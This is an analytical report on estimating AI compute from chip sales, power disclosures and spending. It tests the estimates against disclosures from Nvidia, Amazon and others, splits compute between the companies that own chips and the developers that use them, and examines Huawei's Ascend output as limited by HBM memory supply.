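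When an estimator adds up many sites, independent errors partly cancel, as when an overestimate in Texas offsets an underestimate in Ohio. But a wrong assumption about the power each chip needs shifts both estimates in the same direction, and adding more sites does not reduce that error.

The table below shows how this works for sites of equal size. Each site has an independent error of up to a factor of 1.5, and the last column adds an error of up to a factor of 1.2 that all the sites share. Both errors are given as 90% ranges, and the results are approximate.

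| Number of sites | Independent errors only | With the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| 25 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.21 |

With 100 sites, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the shared error. Real sites differ greatly in size, so their errors cancel less than in the table.

A wrong price for an Nvidia chip is a shared error of this kind. It affects the estimate for every quarter in which Nvidia sold the chip. It also affects estimates of who owns the chips, because Epoch AI bases its estimates of large cloud companies' Nvidia purchases on the same sales model. Adding those companies together does not reduce the price error.

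Shared errors also make it hard to combine the published intervals into a range for the total. The sales data lists a 5th and a 95th percentile for nearly every chip and quarter. Adding up the 5th percentiles gives the right lower end for the total only if all the errors run in the same direction. Treating the quarters as independent makes the range too narrow. It is better to draw each shared input once per simulation run and use that value for every quarter, but this requires the model itself, not just its published output.

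Errors that affect every year equally distort growth rates less than totals. Epoch AI converted the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed into 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much. If the conversion were 20% too high in both years, both totals would be too high by the same percentage, but the growth multiple would be unchanged. It would be wrong only if the error differed between the two years, for example because OpenAI installed newer chips earlier or later than assumed.

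Sources that agree may share the same error. Epoch AI describes a relative consensus that H100 prices were in the low to mid $20,000s by 2024 and 2025. Three of the reports it lists rely on one firm, SemiAnalysis: its average price for 2024, its server price for 2025, and a *Financial Times* article that quotes it. If SemiAnalysis misjudged the price, all three are wrong, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

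The checks on packaging estimates have a similar weakness. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 8.6% of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025 and Google about 13%, and notes that the industry website SemiWiki gives 8% and 13%. But Epoch AI took its total capacity figures partly from SemiWiki, so an error in them could affect both sets of percentages. The agreement is still some evidence about how many wafers each company used. For memory, TrendForce gives Nvidia 68% of the market by value and AMD 10%, compared with Epoch AI's 69% and 7%. Such comparisons can expose a mistake by one estimator, but they are weaker evidence than a count from the company that sold the chips.

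### Nvidia's disclosure

Jensen Huang's count of Nvidia's shipments outside China through October 2025 is the largest disclosure available for checking the estimates. The table compares it with Epoch AI's model, assuming that his 6 million Blackwells are dies and that each finished chip equals 2.5 H100e. The small print on his slide lists two GPUs per Blackwell chip, which supports reading the 6 million as dies.

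| | Modeled | Disclosed | Modeled ÷ disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.08 |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 |
| All chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | 0.98 |
| All chips in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.5 million | 0.93 |

The model's estimate of the total number of chips is almost exactly right, but partly because it counts too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells, and these errors offset each other. Since Blackwells are more powerful, its estimate of total computing power is 7% too low.

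Rounding could explain the difference for Hoppers but probably not for Blackwells. The model's 2.54 million Blackwells contain 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million rather than 6 million. Overestimated prices cannot explain the whole difference either. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's price ranges, the same revenue would represent about 2.87 million Blackwells, which is short of 3 million.

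A wrong split of revenue between the two generations would help explain both errors. The model's 300,000 extra Hoppers represent roughly $9 billion. If that money came from Blackwells instead, it would add about 220,000 of them and bring the total to 2.76 million, or 5.5 million dies, which rounds to 6 million. Epoch AI considers this possible, although Nvidia's comments about the split in 2025 were fairly specific. Epoch AI also used prices for chips sold in Grace-Blackwell systems, while some customers bought cheaper versions. Most likely, the prices were a little too high and some revenue was assigned to the wrong generation.

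The Hopper result is weak evidence for the model because Epoch AI used the disclosure to set its prices. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Correcting the bug lowered the prices and raised the estimated number of Hoppers above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the total almost unchanged. This was a sensible use of the evidence, but the adjustment partly explains why the estimate of 4.3 million is close to Nvidia's 4 million. Without it, the difference could have been much larger. At $25,000 each, the $126 billion that Epoch AI attributes to Hoppers would represent 5 million chips.

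Epoch AI reports no similar adjustment to its Blackwell prices, so the Blackwell comparison is a better test. It is still not a blind test, because Huang gave his figures before Epoch AI first published its data.

### Amazon's disclosure

In early January 2026, You and colleagues estimated that Amazon had deployed 2–3 million Trainium2s by the end of 2025, with a best guess of 2.5 million. Amazon provided a blind test of this estimate on 5 February, when it announced that 1.4 million had "landed".

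Uncertainty about what "landed" means and which date the statement describes is too small to explain the difference. If "landed" means that the chips were running, the number delivered would be higher. The statement seems to describe early February, so the number at the end of December would be lower. Epoch AI thinks these two ambiguities could change the figure by about 10%. Even if the figure were 10% higher, at 1.54 million, it would be far below the bottom of the original range.

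The estimate was too high because it overcounted the chips at the two Rainier sites and underestimated their share of all Trainium2s. You and colleagues counted 1.3 million chips at the sites and assumed that these were about half of the total. Their count included a million chips at New Carlisle, the number Amazon had said it would have online by the end of the year. Epoch AI later put New Carlisle at only 714,000 in late December, which reduces the two sites to 1.03 million, or 74% of the 1.4 million Trainium2s Amazon disclosed.

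| | January estimate | After Amazon's disclosure | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2s at the two sites | 1.3 million | 1.03 million | 1.26 times too high |
| Share of all Trainium2s | 52% | 74% | 1.42 times too high |
| All Trainium2s | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.79 times too high |

Neither error was unusual, but both raised the total. The 1.03 million figure is still an estimate, so the split between the two errors is approximate.

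Evidence from packaging had pointed to a lower number. Morgan Stanley had forecast in early 2025 that TSMC would package enough for 1.1–1.4 million Trainium2s that year. A SemiAnalysis chart suggested that Amazon's 2025 production was about four times that of 2024. Adding 25% to Morgan Stanley's figures to cover 2024 gives a cumulative total of 1.4–1.75 million, a range that includes Amazon's number.

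Morgan Stanley's forecast seemed too low to You and colleagues, because the chips they had located already came close to it. They treated their count of those chips as a lower bound and trusted it over the forecast, their upper bound. Amazon's disclosure suggests that the count was the less reliable of the two, since it included chips that Amazon had only planned to have running. They had some reason to doubt the forecast, since it was made almost a year earlier and was not a hard bound, but giving it even moderate weight would have moved their best guess well below 2.5 million.

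The Monte Carlo interval of 1.3–2.7 million contains 1.4 million, but only near the bottom: about one run in twelve gives a number that low or lower. The interval is not a successful prediction, because it appears only in documentation that Epoch AI wrote after Amazon's disclosure. The range published beforehand, 2–3 million, did not include 1.4 million.

In March, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by 1.1 million, to 1.4 million. This cut the Amazon figure by over 40% but had little effect on the world total, because the excess chips amounted to about 740,000 H100 equivalents, less than 5% of the world's stock in the January data.

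### Smaller checks from 2026

Other disclosures in 2026 allow partial tests. Morgan Stanley had also forecast that about 180,000 of Amazon's next chip, Trainium3, would be made in 2025. On Amazon's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Trainium3 "just started shipping at the start of 2026". TSMC may have packaged some of the chips in 2025, so the forecast was not necessarily wrong about production, but it would have been almost entirely wrong as a count of deliveries. Epoch AI had left Trainium3 out of its 2025 figures for lack of evidence, and that now looks right. Jassy also said that Amazon's chip business was earning over $20 billion a year, but that figure includes general-purpose processors, so it can't be used to check estimates of the number of AI chips.

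Some analysts estimated that Cambricon shipped 25,000–26,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024, according to Epoch AI. In its 2025 annual report, the company later reported making 127,673 chips in 2025, 409.84% more than in 2024, which implies that it made about 25,042 in 2024. This is close to the analysts' estimate, assuming that all the chips made in 2024 were Siyuan 590s.

Meta's disclosure in March 2026 helps test a different assumption, that the chips Epoch AI does not track make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips. Most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If there were 900,000 of them and each had a fifth of an H100's power, they would add 180,000 H100e, or about 1% of the world total at the end of 2025. Meta's chips alone are therefore unlikely to push the untracked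 share above 10%, but the disclosure doesn't cover the other companies that Epoch AI leaves out.

### Whether the intervals are well calibrated

An estimator is well calibrated if, over many estimates, about 90% of their 90% intervals contain the true value. A single miss or a few hits cannot show whether an estimator is well calibrated. A well-calibrated estimator should still miss about one time in ten, and someone whose 90% intervals contain the true value only half the time would still get three hits in a row one time in eight.

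Very few estimates of AI chips have been fairly tested. The Hopper comparison is weak evidence because Epoch AI adjusted its prices to fit. The Blackwell figure falls just inside or just outside the estimated range, depending on how Huang rounded it. The Trainium2 estimate clearly missed, although You and colleagues called 2–3 million a "plausible range" and did not give it a probability. The forecasts and analyst estimates used in the smaller checks had no intervals.

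If Blackwell counts as a hit and Trainium2 as a miss, the record is weak evidence that the intervals are overconfident. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the intervals contain the true value 90% of the time or 50% of the time. One hit and one miss have a probability of 0.09 in the first case (0.9 × 0.1) and 0.25 in the second (0.5 × 0.5), so the reader should then favor the second by a little under 3 to 1. One more hit would reduce those odds to about 3 to 2.

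Around twenty independent tests would show much more clearly whether an estimator's 90% intervals contain the true value as often as they should. An estimator whose intervals contain it 90% of the time would have an 87% chance of getting at least 17 out of 20 right, compared with 11% if they contain it only 70% of the time. Estimates of the same chip's sales in successive quarters would not count as independent tests, because they share price assumptions.

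Most of the available tests also involve American companies that chose to publish a number. Accurate estimates for Nvidia, whose revenue is public, are little evidence that estimates for Google's TPUs or Huawei's chips are accurate. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its Trainium estimates, and the outcomes so far support that judgment. Knowing which estimates are weaker is useful even if the width of each interval is wrong.

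For a chip whose maker publishes neither its revenue nor its sales, a factor of 2 either way is a more prudent range than the usual 1.5. The estimate for Amazon's chips was off by a factor of 1.8, and there is no good reason to think that was the worst case. The world total needs less widening because Nvidia's disclosed shipments make up 11.5 million H100e, or about 70%, of the 16.5 million in the January data for the end of September 2025. If the other 5 million were off by a factor of 1.8, the total would be between 14.3 and 20.5 million, or 13% lower to 24% higher. (Nvidia's figures run almost a month later, so the undisclosed part is somewhat larger than 5 million.) A factor of about 1.25 is therefore reasonable for the stock in late 2025, if Huang was counting dies. The stock in late 2026 needs a wider range, because more than 60% of it arrived after the period his figures cover.

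## How much compute does one developer own or use?

An estimator can divide the world total among companies by who owns the chips or by who uses them, and the results differ greatly. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used only about 1.6 million. OpenAI owned almost no chips but used about 1.7 million H100e, which may have been about as much as DeepMind used.

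OpenAI rents its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google needs chips for its cloud customers and for products such as search, and Meta uses many of its own to choose which posts and ads people see. Among the leading developers, only SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) owned most of the compute it used at that date.

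### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers

Chips that a company designs for itself are easy to assign. Epoch AI assigns Google every TPU sold through 2025 and Amazon every Trainium. Nvidia has many customers, so Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia chips each large customer has by multiplying its estimate of Nvidia's unit sales by that customer's share of Nvidia's data center revenue.

Nvidia does not disclose these shares for individual companies, but it has repeatedly disclosed a combined share for large cloud providers. They accounted for about half of its data center revenue in the quarters ending in January, April and July 2025. Epoch AI takes this group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and relies on analysts' estimates for individual companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5%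 and Google 5.6%. Data center products made up 88% of Nvidia's revenue at the time, so dividing each of these shares by 0.88 gives the company's share of data center revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated chip purchases instead, and found that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, more than twice as many as any other customer.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | Share used for 2025 |
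|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

The combined share limits how far any of these estimates can be wrong. Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37% in the 2024 column. If those shares had stayed the same in 2025, Oracle would have needed 13% to bring the group to Nvidia's 50%. That is as much as Meta, although Oracle's capital spending was only about half of Meta's. Epoch AI therefore gave Oracle part of the missing revenue and raised Amazon and Google as well. (The 2025 shares of the four cloud providers add up to slightly less than 50% because the group's share fell in the quarter ending in January 2026.)

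A fixed total also means that overestimating one company's share leads to underestimating another's. If Google had bought 15% of Nvidia's output, the other four companies' combined share would be 6 percentage points lower, leaving Microsoft or Meta with less than their spending suggests. The five companies' combined purchases are therefore known more accurately than any one company's.

Reported orders help set rough minimums. By January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, and $10 billion was about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue that year. But customers canceled or delayed some of these orders when the racks overheated. Press reports can also misstate what an order covers. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Blackwells for Stargate Abilene. That is $100,000 each, but a Blackwell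 in a complete rack cost less than $50,000. The $40 billion may have included buildings or a later expansion.

The last step converts revenue into chip counts. Large cloud companies pay about 5–10% less per chip than other buyers, so their share of the chips is higher than their share of the revenue. If they make up half of the market and get a discount d, the correction factor is (1 − 0.5d) ÷ (1 − d), which adds 3–6% to their chip counts.

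### Meta's 340,000 Hoppers

Companies rarely disclose how many Nvidia chips they buy, but in January 2024 Meta announced plans to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024, so this would be roughly 12.5% of sales. Omdia's count for Meta was a third lower, at 224,000, but Omdia's total for Nvidia was also lower, perhaps because that total covered only part of the year. Omdia's figures imply that Meta accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Epoch AI uses a share of 11% for Meta in 2024, which is between the two estimates.

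Meta never confirmed that it had carried out the plan. It had also said that its total stock would reach the equivalent of 600,000 Hoppers by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 603,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at that point (90% interval 448,000 to 804,000). The match is encouraging, although Meta's target was already public when Epoch AI made the estimate.

Meta's accounts allow another test. Its capital spending covers land, buildings and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, but the part that goes to Nvidia should not shrink while the company is expanding its AI work. That part is

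Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending = Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue × that revenue ÷ Meta's capital spending

In 2025 Meta's capital spending was $72 billion and Nvidia's data center revenue was roughly $200 billion. If Meta provided 11% of that revenue, it paid Nvidia about $22 billion, or 31% of its capital spending. At 13% it paid $26 billion, or 36%. When Epoch AI assumed that Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue stayed at 11%, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia fell in 2025. This seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

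The test can rule out large errors. A share of 30% would have cost Meta $60 billion, leaving $12 billion for its buildings and everything else. But the test can't distinguish 13% from 11%, the share Epoch AI got for 2025 in a separate calculation based on Meta's spending. The test is even weaker for other companies, because Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses and Google's includes data centers full of TPUs.

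The five companies in the table above increased their share of the world's AI compute, including custom chips, from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the delivered stock is 20 million H100e, a 71% share is about 14 million H100e.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

The best evidence of how much compute a developer uses is OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity, which roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into compute, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI kept the chips it already rented and added new ones in the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. It then divides the added power by the IT power each kind of chip needs, as in the estimates for single sites.

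| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 926 W | 0.32 | 350 |
| H100 | 1,454 W | 1 | 690 |
| B200 in an NVL72 rack | 2,090 W | 2.5 | 1,200 |

Each generation delivers much more compute for the same electricity, so OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power.

| End of | Power | Estimated compute | Average H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
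| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 920 |

Over the two years, power grew 9.5-fold and compute 17-fold. The 1.3 GW that OpenAI added in 2025 provided about 1,040 H100e per MW, which is what a mixture of Hoppers and Blackwells would give. The growth rates are approximate because OpenAI rounded its figures. The starting figure of about 0.2 GW could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 GW before rounding, so power may have grown anywhere from 7-fold to 13-fold.

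The main uncertainty about how much compute OpenAI has is whether the company meant IT power or the total power of its sites. Epoch AI puts the chance that it meant IT power at 90%, because technology companies usually quote that figure and because the other reading would leave OpenAI with just over a million H100e. The median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The possibility that OpenAI meant total power extends the lower half of that range.

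Spending provides a check that does not use the power figures:

H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these sums to estimate 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, within 6% of the estimate from the power method. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about 30% more than the power method. The spending method is less reliable because the estimator has to guess both the price of compute and how fast spending rose within each year.

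### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September 2026. The last column shows the width of each range as a factor either way.

| Developer | Median H100e | 90% interval | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.4 |
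| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.1 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e in operation, which is 38% of the roughly 16 million that were running worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) likewise concluded that the five developers probably used less than half. Other model developers, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics presumably account for much of the rest.

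The estimate of DeepMind's compute has a wide range because Google has never disclosed how much the laboratory gets. Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 69% of them, or 3.4 million, were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, with a range of 32% to 67%. If the errors in these estimates are independent, the overall percentage accounts for nearly two-thirds of the uncertainty in the final figure. If Google published that percentage, the range would narrow from a factor of 1.6 to about 1.3.

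Meta's range has the same cause. Its laboratory's share of the company's running chips could be from 33% to 80%, an interval Epoch AI itself calls rough.

SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025 could be estimated directly from chip counts, because nearly all of it was at two sites in Memphis and the company had disclosed the number of chips. Colossus 1 held 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first phase of Colossus 2 held 110,000 Blackwells. Together they amount to 554,000 H100e. The remaining uncertainty is about a few rented chips and whether part of the next phase was already running. Epoch AI gives a higher estimate in its methodology, 635,000 with a range of 587,000 to 787,000, so even a well-documented developer's figure can depend on which version of a model is used.

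The capacity estimate for Anthropic is more questionable because it comes from a competitor. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, 42% as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year or that its chips may have been cheaper.

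Anthropic's later prospectus only partly supports the first explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists compute and infrastructure costs of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025. If the $6.8 billion covers the same costs, they nearly doubled in the second half. But the rate in early 2026 was only about $13 billion a year, roughly half of what OpenAI's spending would have reached by the end of 2025 if it grew smoothly. For both medians in the table to be right, Anthropic must have paid about $1.30 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $1.65. This difference is plausible because much of Anthropic's compute consists of cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. An overestimate in OpenAI's memo would also explain the gap.

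### Whether OpenAI led DeepMind

OpenAI's median is 10% higher than DeepMind's, but most of its range lies inside DeepMind's. To estimate the chance that OpenAI was really ahead, suppose that both quantities are lognormal and independent, with the published medians. A 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of each logarithm is

σ = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

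This gives standard deviations of 0.17 for OpenAI and 0.28 for DeepMind, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.17² + 0.28²) = 0.33. The medians differ by ln(1.743 ÷ 1.583) = 0.096, or 0.29 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the chance that OpenAI led is about 62%. But OpenAI's actual distribution is lopsided, and centering both curves on the middle of the intervals instead of the medians lowers the chance to 54%, so "about 60%" is as precise as the data allow.

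The errors in the two estimates are not quite independent either, because a longer delay between sale and installation would lower both. Shared errors cancel when the estimates are compared, but even a correlation of 0.5 would raise the 62% only to 65%.

The definition of "use" matters far more. DeepMind's estimate includes the chips that run its Gemini models for Google's cloud customers, but OpenAI's probably excludes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%, and an increase of that size would raise OpenAI's chance of having led to 83%. Whether to include them depends on the purpose, because they reflect how widely people use OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could not have reassigned them to research.

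The same method gives a 92% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic. Epoch AI is more confident, partly because OpenAI had raised much more money, and describes Anthropic as almost certainly well behind.

Overlapping ranges can exaggerate the doubt about which owner has more compute. Epoch AI points out that two companies' ranges for Nvidia chips both include the uncertainty in Nvidia's total sales. An error in that total raises or lowers the estimates for Microsoft and Meta together, so which of them ranks higher depends only on their shares of those sales.

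### Commitments and announced gigawatts

By autumn 2026, the most prominent figures about developers' compute described money they had agreed to spend. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a September Reuters figure for Anthropic of at least $518 billion over a decade and an October MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a total of up to $567 billion from the public prospectus. In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported $900.9 billion from an amended filing. The totals cover different contracts, and some include spending that is only possible, so the differences between them do not measure growth in Anthropic's stock of chips.

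None of these figures measures a stock of chips. Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion, or 8%, was due within twelve months of September 2026, and about half was due after 2030. Much of the money is for chips that no one has made yet. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and that it spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year.

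Some commitments are also easy to end. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. At the full monthly fee, 90 days of payments come to less than $4 billion of the $45 billion.

Announced gigawatts have similar problems. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s in late 2025 and early 2026, and in March 2026 Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 GW for Anthropic that year. Epoch AI converts this to about 600,000 chips, which would provide 1.4 million H100e. Counting the full gigawatt at the end of 2025 would have more than doubled the estimate of Anthropic's compute, although Broadcom had probably delivered few or none of the chips by then. The compute per gigawatt also depends on the type of chip, since a gigawatt of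 Trainium2s would provide only about 750,000 H100e.

Actual spending is a better guide to how much compute a developer uses. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You, who finds that its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending $40 billion a year would pay for 3.5 million H100e at $1.30 per H100e-hour, or 1.5 million at $3. Prices in 2026 vary at least that much. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, presumably Blackwells, to Google for $920 million a month from October, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Anthropic's prospectus lists the types of chip it uses but not their proportions or power, so it doesn't show which price to apply.

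Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW by the end of the year. At 1,000–1,200 H100e per MW, OpenAI would then have 5–7 million H100e. Epoch AI has not formally estimated either company's compute for that date.

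### Counting rented chips once

In mid-2026 SpaceX's two Memphis sites held about 1.4 million H100e. SpaceX had rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic, which left at most 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. Adding SpaceX's 1.4 million to Anthropic's total would count Colossus 1 twice.

Chips can even appear three times, because some cloud companies rent capacity from others and rent it out again. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft does this with chips from smaller providers. A site's name may not make clear who owns it. Among the largest sites Epoch AI lists, Oracle owns "OpenAI Stargate Abilene" and Amazon owns "Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle".

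Adding the compute developers use to the compute owners hold would cause a large error at world scale. The five biggest owners had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the five developers used 6.1 million, most of which is already part of the 14 million. Adding the two figures gives just over 20 million, which equals the entire delivered stock and would leave no AI chips for anyone else.

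A grid with a row for each owner and a column for each user avoids the problem, because every chip belongs in exactly one cell. The row totals show how much compute each owner has, the column totals show how much each user uses, and both sets add up to the same world total. Chips that run a developer's models on a cloud company's own service need a consistent rule for whether they count as the developer's use. Epoch AI includes them for Anthropic, which pays for that compute, but not for OpenAI, which did not pay for it.

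All the cells must also count chips at the same stage. Epoch AI's owner estimates mostly count chips sold, while its user estimates count chips in operation. Google owned 5 million H100e, and DeepMind used 1.6 million. Of the remaining 3.4 million, about 1.6 million were probably not yet running, so subtracting DeepMind's figure from Google's probably overstates how much compute was serving cloud customers and other Google products.

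## What can be estimated when supply is hidden or disputed?

Among large countries, China's stock of AI compute is the hardest to estimate. Chinese companies buy AI chips from domestic designers, import some legally, obtain others from smugglers, and rent computing power abroad. Some chips sold as Chinese contain foreign dies and memory. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, publishes no unit sales for its Ascend chips, so estimators work from component supplies, court cases, online listings and customs records. Their figures for the same year can differ by a factor of four.

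### Huawei's output in 2025

In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce asserted that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000–400,000. Bernstein estimated about 700,000. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs and the rest 910Bs. Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 adds little because it relies mainly on SemiAnalysis's counts.

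| Source | Chips in 2025 | H100e | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000 | at most 154,000 | Chips made in China |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | at most 308,000 | Production plans |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 390,000 | Analysts' estimate |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 556,000 | Finished chips, with dies from any factory |

The first two H100e figures assume that every chip was a 910C. Bernstein's figures average 0.56 H100e per chip, which implies that about half were the weaker 910B. Bernstein's chip count is 13% below that of Patel and colleagues, but its estimate of total computing power is 30% lower.

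The Commerce figure may exclude chips with foreign dies. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of export controls, and the 805,000 figure includes chips built from them. Those dies alone could have supplied all the chips that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 (507,000, mostly 910Bs) and 2025. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so the chips required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed.

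There is physical evidence that many of the dies in Huawei's AI chips came from TSMC. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies and Korean memory, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calls it a misconception that the chip is made in China. McGuire suggests that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, may have made few or none of the dies. If Commerce counted only chips with Chinese dies, its figure of 200,000 could be right, or even too high, even if Huawei shipped four times as many chips in total.

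Confusing dies with chips, or capacity with output, can produce different numbers from the same evidence. The 805,000 chips contain about 1.46 million dies. Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they did not expect Huawei to finish that many chips. Similar numbers can also refer to different years. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis estimated only 200,000–300,000 finished chips for 2025. The September article by Patel and colleagues gives 250,000–300,000, but for 2026 and assuming that Huawei has run out of foreign memory.

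Figures for 2024 vary just as widely. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a report of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, about 40% of SemiAnalysis's later figure for all Ascend chips that year.

### How memory limits the count

Each 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, and the scarcer of the two limits how many Huawei can build. China procured about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, according to Patel and colleagues, including the 7 million that Samsung shipped just before American controls took effect. That is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs or 3.25 million 910Bs, which have four stacks each. These totals are equivalent to about 1.25 million and 1.1 million H100e respectively, so the limit on compute hardly depends on which model Huawei chose to build.

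Domestic memory supports far fewer chips. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910C chips.

| Supply | Quantity | 910Cs it could support |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | 2.9 million | 1.45 million |
| SMIC dies, 2025 forecast | about 2.5 million | 1.25 million |
| Foreign HBM stockpile | 13 million stacks | 1.6 million |
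| CXMT's HBM, 2026 forecast | 2 million stacks | 250,000 |

China can make logic dies in quantity more easily than memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. If Huawei got a tenth of that capacity, with 80 dies per wafer and a 30% yield, it would receive about 1.3 million working dies a year, enough for 650,000 910Cs. With memory for only 250,000 910Cs, Huawei would have to store about 800,000 of those dies. Doubling SMIC's output would not increase the number of finished chips, because memory would still limit it to 250,000.

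China's requests in trade talks suggest that memory is the tighter limit. It asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography tools. The HBM request is hard to reconcile with a total of 200,000 Ascends in 2025, which would have used 1.6 million stacks and left most of the stockpile unused. Huawei could have been saving memory for later, but SemiAnalysis's higher count explains the shortage better.

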